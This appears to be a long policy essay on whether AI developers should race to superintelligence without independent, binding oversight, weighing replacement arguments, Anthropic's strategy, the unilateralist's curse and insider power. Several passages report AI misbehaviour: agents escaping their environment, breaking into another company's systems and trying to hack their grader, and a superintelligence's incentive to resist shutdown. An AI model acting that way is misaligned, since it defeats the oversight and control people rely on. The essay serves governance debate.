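# Should a Developer Race to Superintelligence Without Independent, Binding Oversight?

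## The claim and the situation it addresses

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of companies are competing to do so, and in September 2026 several people inside those companies publicly warned that the competition had become dangerous. As Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI.

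One view, called the oversight condition, is that a developer in that position should race to superintelligence only if it is under independent and binding oversight.

A developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models, usually a company but possibly a state project. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model is not a developer in this sense. The leader is the developer closest to superintelligence, and a follower is one trying to catch up. Many writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use AGI to mean systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they think superintelligence may follow soon after. Arguments about a race to AGI therefore mostly apply to a race to superintelligence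 too.

A developer races when it develops as fast as possible, and accepts more risk to do so, in order to finish ahead of its rivals or avoid falling behind them. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, offers a more precise test in *Principles for the AGI Race*. A developer is racing if it takes an action that would be bad, counting only the effects on everyone else, because the action improves its chance of winning and it thinks its own victory would be better for the world than a rival's. By this test, a developer can be racing even if its speed doesn't affect anyone else's.

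Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company's "Race to the Top" strategy means setting an example of responsible practice and letting competition for staff and customers spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Coxon, who worked at Anthropic, thinks both companies are racing in the ordinary sense.

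Oversight is independent when the developer does not control the overseers, whether by appointing them, removing them, paying them at its discretion or other means. It is binding when the developer must follow the overseers' decisions and cannot waive them, and when those decisions are backed by a sanction or a direct power to stop work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, as Saunders describes it, was neither independent nor binding, because it sat inside the company and the chief executive could override its advice on deploying a model. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is labelled "morally binding", but Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

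### The argument

1. Superintelligence could cause irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Racing raises that risk.
3. A developer that is racing is a poor judge of its own case.
4. Only a check that the developer cannot override corrects for this.
5. So, without such a check, a developer should not race.

The appeal to consent needs qualifying, because few people would ban aeroplanes or chemical plants just for endangering people who never agreed to the risk. But a public authority decides on behalf of those people how safe an aeroplane has to be, and an airline can ground a faulty one. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off, since being switched off would thwart almost any aim it had. The last chance to correct a mistake may therefore come before the system is finished.

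AI developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Although a poll is not a vote and this one covered only Americans, its results make it hard to claim that the public has tacitly consented.

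The likelihood of the harm is disputed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The argument doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires only a more than negligible risk of irreversible harm.

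Racing raises the risk partly by definition, because racing means accepting more risk. The substantive question is whether it raises the risk for the world as a whole. Racing leaves less time for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to weaken safety practices and regulation across the field. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a standard reason for racing, then a race also raises the risk of war between great powers. Still, the total risk could fall if a careful developer's racing displaces a reckless one, and those who want a careful developer in the lead rely on this possibility.

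One can call a racing developer a poor judge without accusing it of bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Saunders goes further and believes that even people who have spent years building something and making it safe cannot think critically enough about how it might go wrong, which would disqualify a company's safety staff as well as its executives.

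If the developer's judgment is the problem, advice does not solve it, because the developer also judges the advice. That is why the premise calls for a check the developer cannot override. Its weakest part is the claim that only such a check would work. Lawsuits, resignations and nervous investors put pressure on a developer even when no one has the power to stop it, and whether that pressure is enough is an empirical question. The overseer will also have biases, so the premise requires the overseer's errors to be less dangerous than the developer's, which depends a good deal on who the overseer is.

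The conclusion also needs the principle that nobody should impose a grave and irreversible risk on others based on a judgment that no one else can correct. Saunders defends a similar principle. Before anyone imposes a significant risk on others, he would require overwhelming evidence of net benefit and independent review of the case for it. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough for him, but benefits ten times as large might be. Someone who thinks that only expected consequences matter can reject the principle and treat missing oversight as one consideration among several.

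### How strong the claim is

People who accept the argument can mean different things by "should not race". Some may mean a strict prohibition, under which a developer without oversight must hold back even if it is certain that a worse one will win. Others may mean a strong presumption that gives way in extreme circumstances, such as when there is solid evidence that a far more dangerous actor is about to gain a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals) and every alternative has failed. On the mildest reading, the lack of oversight is only one factor that counts against racing.

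The mildest reading is easy to accept but changes little, because it leaves the weighing to the developer, whose judgment is in doubt. The strong presumption shares some of this problem, because someone has to decide when circumstances are extreme. Saunders's rules would limit the damage by requiring a racing developer to write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, gather real intelligence about its rivals, and make a serious attempt at negotiation even if it expects to fail. His model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He can imagine having joined it to keep Hitler from threatening the world with such a weapon, but he would have wanted to stop once Germany was no longer likely to build one.

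A strict prohibition removes the question of who declares an emergency, but it requires restraint even when restraint would be disastrous. The strong presumption seems the most defensible option, provided that the developer cannot declare an emergency alone.

### What the condition covers

The five steps don't depend on a developer's place in the race. A follower that cuts safety work to catch up imposes the same kind of risk as a leader that cuts it to stay ahead, and a follower close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry. An exemption for followers would also be easy to abuse. Developers keep their best models private for a time, so almost any of them could claim to be behind.

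A developer can refuse to race without refusing to develop AI. Saunders thinks it unrealistic for an AGI lab to send everyone home, and doubts that it would help. He suggests that a lab leaving the race could shift its effort from making models more capable to building products and making models of fixed capability more reliable. A developer can also keep improving its models more slowly. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calls this pacing. Under pacing, training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The boundary between pacing and racing is blurred, but a developer has probably crossed it if it would release a model with a known safety problem because a rival was about to overtake it.

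The oversight condition is also weaker than a call to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping today's safe applications available. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an outright ban on superintelligence. Under the oversight condition, a developer could go ahead, even quickly, if an overseer with the power to refuse had allowed it. The duty falls on the developer now, before any treaty exists.

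Ordinary product regulation covers what a company sells, but the oversight condition applies earlier, to training and to use inside the company. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance, which suggests a failure during testing rather than a fault in a product a customer had bought. The condition is also narrower than product regulation, since it covers only the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* similarly proposed strong public oversight for the most powerful systems and no licences or audits for models below a significant capability threshold.

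### Who is ahead in December 2026

The leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI. In December Anthropic still leads, but narrowly, and the order depends on the kind of task. The best Chinese developers are some months behind. Released models do not show everything developers have built. Axios reports that in September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, stronger than anything it then sold, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

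AI now does much of the work of building AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 it was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday, which measures the volume of work and not its quality. The next stage is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor. Pachocki expects this within a few years, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind*. Mowshowitz also summarises him as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling where necessary, but saying that it cannot solve the problem alone.

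The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent 11 weeks on the study. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

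The central estimate is uncertain. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Messier real-world work may not have sped up as much. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If the doubling is real, a six-month lead now covers as much progress as a year's lead did before, and an overseer who needs three months to assess a model falls twice as far behind. METR's position shows how competition limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"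 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The main objections

- A careful developer does more good at the front, where others copy its safety practices, than it would by holding back.
- Restraint in the United States hands the lead to a hostile state, or as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it, "the Chinese won't pause".
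- One developer's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on, so an agreement among them has to come first.
- The overseer may be worse than the developer, a worry behind the case that Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes against a regulator under White House control.
- Delay costs lives, if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.
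- Oversight is too little to ask, because no existing institution could house such an AI without inviting attack, as Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues.

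## The argument that a careful developer should be at the front

The case for racing assumes that nobody can stop the race. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, a careful company that steps aside may affect when it is built but doesn't prevent it, and a less careful company takes its place. According to this replacement argument, someone who fears the technology should want the most careful developer to be among those likely to finish first.

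The argument only works if some developers would build AI more safely than others, and Amodei thinks they would. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Two companies could build equally capable systems with very different levels of risk.

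In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause, ideally one lasting decades. If no pause comes, he wants safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as they can, stop just short of superintelligence, and do alignment research until the nearest reckless rival is about to overtake them. He wants them to stop late so that the most advanced AI systems can help with the research. A six-month lead allows six months of this work, and two careful companies can act together if both are ahead of everyone else. A company that quit the race years earlier would have no lead to use. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no pause.

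The plan works only if the developer's lead is long enough. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic as following roughly this plan but expects it to have a lead of less than a month to use. That is very little time for a problem that, according to Pachocki, no lab has solved well enough. Nothing forces a company to stop and use its lead, either. The company would lose the most by stopping just when stopping would do the most good, and it alone would decide whether that point had come.

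### The Race to the Top

Amodei's own case depends less on finishing first. Under the "Race to the Top", Anthropic is supposed to lower the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. It publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

Competition for staff is meant to spread other good practices. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when one accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

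Being at the front should also help a developer study safety and influence policy. Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without access to such models could not study them. Size also brings political influence. CA23, who opposes the strategy overall, considers commercial success extremely useful for influencing policy.

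Amodei has tried to show that Anthropic acts on its principles even at a commercial cost. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic of failing to engage with criticism of its leaked draft AI safety bill. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them concerned the Mythos models, which Anthropic had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of the delay.

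Calvin also had a list of nine items. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed out that they predated his call for pacing. Both lists can be accurate. The Mythos delay is real evidence that Anthropic will give up some advantage for safety, although Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced the company's decision in several of the nine cases. But for a company at the frontier, ordinary business includes buying computing power on an enormous scale, which is a large part of racing.

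Amodei writes that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, but he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. It is less clear how much of this influence a company loses by not leading. In his reply to Calvin, he called the strategy "hugely more effective" at the frontier. Anthropic had earlier commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. But in a November footnote, he wrote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind, just not quite as powerfully. If that is right, a company in second place would keep much of the benefit and might accelerate the field less.

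In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the race to the top justifies the race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly good enough could accept his description and still approve of the strategy.

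### The same argument at other companies

Other developers have justified themselves similarly. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. A group of OpenAI researchers left after a dispute with its leadership and started Anthropic in 2021, presenting it as the company that would put safety first. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

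Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta differently in 2024, arguing that releasing models openly would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. This is a case for many developers rather than one careful one. An OpenAI employee has defended Anthropic's existence on similar grounds, saying that he wants OpenAI to succeed but not to become a monopoly, and that competition allows different approaches to safety.

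Each founder may have been sincere, and one may have been right that their company would be the most careful developer. But they cannot all be right, and each new company added a competitor to the race it had cited as its reason for existing. An outsider cannot use the replacement argument to tell a good entrant from a bad one, because both would make it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A developer that cares only that a careful developer gets there first should be willing to make the same promise. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contains no such promise, and OpenAI's has not kept the two companies from competing.

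Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 after almost two years there, thinks the argument also distorts how a company sees its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by its distrust of other developers. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that this gives the company an incentive to keep distrusting them, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh noticed the same incentive in himself and recognised its full extent only after leaving. This is one person's account, but any company that justified itself this way would have the same incentive.

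### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how narrow the margin can be. Suppose several companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company could join. It would have a 30% chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. However, the extra competition would make the other companies hurry, lifting their risk to 24%. The total risk would be:

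0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 24% = 3% + 16.8% = 19.8%

The company halves the danger in the cases where it wins, which lowers the total risk by three percentage points. It makes things worse in the cases where it loses, which adds back 2.8 points, so the net reduction is 0.2 points.

Suppose that commercial pressure raises the company's own risk to 15%. The company is still much safer than any of its rivals, but the total risk is now 21.3%, and the world would have been better off if it had stayed out. The break-even point is about 10.7%, because 0.3 × 10.7% + 16.8% comes to 20%. The company's risk can therefore rise by only about two-thirds of a percentage point before it does net harm, and nobody can measure these risks anywhere near that precisely.

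| Case | Chance the careful company wins | Its risk | Others' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0% | n/a | 20% | 20.0% |
| It joins and stays careful | 30% | 10% | 24% | 19.8% |
| It joins and its standards slip | 30% | 15% | 24% | 21.3% |
| It joins and others copy some of its practices | 30% | 10% | 22% | 18.4% |
| It joins and becomes the favourite | 60% | 10% | 24% | 15.6% |

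The last two rows show what Amodei and Alexander hope for. When there is a 70% chance that someone else wins, cutting the other companies' risk by one point does more than twice as much good as cutting the careful company's own risk by one point. If the careful company's example brings their risk down to 22%, it could let its own risk rise to 15% and still do slightly more good than harm. A company with a 60% chance of winning has an even wider margin, provided that its lead doesn't frighten the others into taking even more risk.

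Entering a race is also a different decision from leaving one. Suppose the careful company has already joined, and leaving would lower the others' risk only to 22%, because they have already bought the computing power and got used to hurrying. The total risk would then be 22%, which is higher than if the company stayed, even with slipped standards. So even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, closing it now could also be one. This comparison leaves out the option of staying and slowing down.

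In the basic case, the argument depends on the developer staying careful, which oversight is meant to ensure. A supporter of racing can reply that oversight might slow only the careful company. If that cut its chance of winning from 30% to 25%, the total risk would rise to 20.5%, even with the company's own risk held at 10%. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the other companies hurry just as much when their careful rival slows down. If their risk fell to 23%, the total would return to about 19.8%. An overseer with authority over all the companies would avoid most of the problem.

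### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Nobody knows how large the real equivalent of the rise from 20% to 24% would be. History offers some evidence about how easily one developer replaces another, but the evidence from different periods conflicts.

Before founding Anthropic, Amodei and several of his future co-founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI language models that showed how much could be gained from scale alone. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to scale the models up as fast as possible while holding back their release. GPT-3 caught the attention of researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook, but executives at Google and Facebook did not commit fully to large language models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hao concludes that no other company in Silicon Valley would have spent as much on scaling before then as OpenAI did.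 An Anthropic employee has disputed her reliability on Anthropic, though this conclusion concerns OpenAI and its competitors. If she is right, "someone else will build it" was a weak argument in 2019. The argument is much stronger in 2026, partly because people who accepted it early went ahead and built these models.

Later events support Anthropic's case. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the AI boom began anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the boom by a few months, but it let a competitor define the market.

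Zarkesh, probably the best-informed critic of Anthropic's conduct in the years since, believes that the company has significantly accelerated the race. He says it pushed the frontier, gave Chinese developers better models to learn from through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks that Anthropic's hawkish attitude towards competitors and China has hampered cooperation, which the worked example leaves out. A company can do harm by making an agreement less likely, even if it never makes a rival train a model sooner.

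Amodei concedes the acceleration but maintains that the record as a whole vindicates the strategy. The two men disagree about the net effect, and neither estimates it. This is a serious gap in the case for racing, which rests entirely on the claim that the developer reduces risk on balance.

### Early assurances and later conduct

Anthropic did not always aim to lead. In March 2023 Amodei said on a podcast that the company shouldn't be racing ahead or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month, warned against letting research done for safety accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. At least one early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, reportedly came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it pushed the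 boundaries of AI capability.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argued in late 2025 that these and other episodes make its leadership untrustworthy. He says that Amodei gave investors and recruits assurances he did not keep, and that the company lobbied against rules it claimed to want. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It objected to penalties before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency that would have come close to independent, binding oversight, with the power to set, audit and enforce safety requirements. Anthropic argued that the field was too young to have established best practices, and that an agency without experience of building frontier models might do more harm than good.

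Several Anthropic employees have answered charges of this kind. Some said that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, only a priority at the time. One said that Anthropic had tried to weaken a strong bill that had no prospect of becoming law so that it could pass. The governor vetoed the bill. The same employee considered many of the accusations slanted, knew of private information that pointed the other way, and kept a written list of red lines that would make him resign. Others with no stake in the company objected that Samin had treated changes of mind as evidence of deceit.

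The charge of dishonesty is hard to settle from outside, since much depends on what Amodei said in private and how his listeners understood it. The change of direction is easier to establish. Zarkesh, who believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world, saw it from inside. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it should push towards recursive self-improvement. Each step made sense to people who believed that the world was safer with Anthropic ahead. Zarkesh was troubled by how much justification had come to be needed for any decision that might make the company lose its position.

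The argument is vulnerable to this kind of drift even if the company acts in good faith. In the worked example, a careful company does harm at 15% whether it got there through cynicism or a series of reasonable compromises. The employee's red lines are a real safeguard, but they depend on staff noticing the drift and being willing to leave, and the company can replace those who do. Some have left and asked for more than red lines. Joe Benton, who managed an Anthropic team working on how to supervise advanced AI systems, called for greater transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026).

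### Have safety practices spread?

The argument depends heavily on a careful developer's influence on its rivals. The clearest evidence of such influence is the spread of safety policies, which are developers' published rules on which risks require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the British government was also asking companies for such policies that autumn, ahead of its AI safety summit. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which leaves rivals a weaker standard to match.

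Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, are a more recent example. Anthropic committed to them before any rule required it, and the White House accord then urged the whole industry to take similar steps. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the call for pacing within days, though a company gives up very little by responding favourably. CA23 concludes overall that Anthropic has "probably" made some of its competitors' practices better than they would otherwise have been, and that its models are plainly better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

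Amodei's evidence from recruitment is plausible, but it supports his own strategy. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practices it values, so other companies may misjudge how much those practices matter to recruits.

Companies, including the careful one, have also changed their practices because of public exposure rather than anyone's good example. Anthropic used to have some departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company and from revealing the ban. OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024. That July, after a critic drew attention to Anthropic's agreements, the company said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

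A developer also doesn't need the best reputation for safety to set a good example. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and independent testers rank OpenAI second, but it was recently the first to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded figures at any lab. Zarkesh regards the disclosure as a true olive branch, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to suit its own competitive position. He reasons that a shared measure of progress could help companies agree on a pace, and that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

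Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who writes as So8res, leaves open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he insists in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. A developer that says it is racing only because others are would therefore have to work for rules that bind all of them, including rules that might make it lose the lead.

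## Why a developer's own judgment may not be enough

In the worked example, a careful company would do net harm if its own risk exceeded about 10.7%. In practice, the company would estimate that risk itself and decide whether it was low enough. It could make an honest mistake or interpret the evidence in its own favor. Even a company that judged the risk correctly could become too powerful for anyone to correct later, and the people it put at risk might still be entitled to a say in the decision.

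### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose six developers are each deciding whether to go ahead with a powerful new system that is in fact unsafe. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe. It takes only one of them going ahead to cause harm, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%.

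Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N agents makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance approaches 1 as N grows, even if nobody is selfish and the errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic. The average estimate would be about right, but the project goes ahead if even the highest estimate alone is above zero.

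An agent that knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favorably. Under simple assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent in a group of four that all make this correction should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. The agents can also share their evidence, or hold a majority vote and abide by the result.

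The 47% figure is correct only if the developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Researchers move between the companies, which build similar systems and use many of the same safety techniques. If all six relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone went ahead would fall to 10%. But a vote would then be useless, because the flaw would mislead every voter. In the middle row below, half of each developer's 10% comes from a flaw that all six share.

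| Source of the errors | At least one developer wrongly goes ahead | At least four of six wrongly vote to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 31% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

When developers tend to make the same errors, the curse is milder, but they are also less able to catch one another's mistakes. This makes a check by people who do not share those errors more valuable.

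The model also assumes that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. Amodei disagrees in the case of AI, because he thinks the risk depends on how a developer trains and safeguards its models. If he is right, the first company to go ahead may be the one that has built the safest system. But it may also be the one that has most overestimated its own safety, and it cannot easily tell which on its own.

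A vote among the leading labs would also leave out most people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build, because such people seldom start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means.

The main objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deference might not have improved the historical record. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access presumably thought it wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Galileo, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already conform too much. These examples are a fair warning against deference as a general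 rule, but these people were defying institutions far more powerful than themselves, and a mistake by Galileo about the planets could not have destroyed anything.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better way to tell the cases apart, based on whether later checks can catch mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though other chemists might not, because later trials can catch the dangers. Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he described future AI as fitting all three. On this view, good oversight would let developers be bolder, as drug trials do for chemists.

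The curse also works in reverse when any one of several bodies can block a project, because the most pessimistic of them decides. If six regulators each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe system, at least one would refuse it 47% of the time. This is a reason to have one overseer, or several that decide jointly.

### Money, prestige and fear of rivals

The example so far assumes that the developers have no stake in whether they go ahead. If a conflict of interest raised each developer's chance of wrongly going ahead from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the six did so would rise from 47% to 74%.

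Görgen reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, while its prospectus for going public devotes about 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors, including the possibility of existential risk to humanity. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan for pacing would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. Even so, the plan could still be a good one, since a good rule can also benefit the company that proposes it.

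A motive for bias doesn't prove bias, but events at OpenAI provide more direct evidence. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Görgen, citing The New York Times, writes that management told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this account is right, the company knew about the problem, and commercial pressure affected how it responded.

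Saunders describes an earlier case, from when OpenAI was drafting its first safety policy. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk for systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, but did not rule out releasing such a system. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders gives the company credit for this, but reports that many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

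Fear of a rival can distort judgment even when no money is involved. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and that he set off Britain's atomic programme by confiding in people he worked with. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

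A conflict of interest does most damage when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for one of Anthropic's thresholds. Under the company's safety policy, the threshold is met if AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of AI progress, or if Anthropic expects it to. Anthropic found this so hard to define that it revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document from the day before said Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's trajectory and the earlier document was about a single model.

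This episode is partly to Anthropic's credit, because a company determined to flatter itself could have kept saying no. But Anthropic made the announcement to investors, whom it is illegal to mislead, so the law may be part of the reason it stopped saying no.

### Power that outgrows its checks

A developer with excellent judgment and no conflict of interest could still become too powerful. If superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage, courts, regulators and voters might no longer be able to make the developer do anything. They would have to rely on the goodwill of its leaders and their successors.

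*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could help people seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work would remove that obstacle. The report describes three main dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself. The leaders of an AI company are well placed to do all three, as are heads of state.

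Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should have controls strong enough to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It does plan to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff. Google DeepMind judges that, for the misuse risks it tracks, background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insiders for now.

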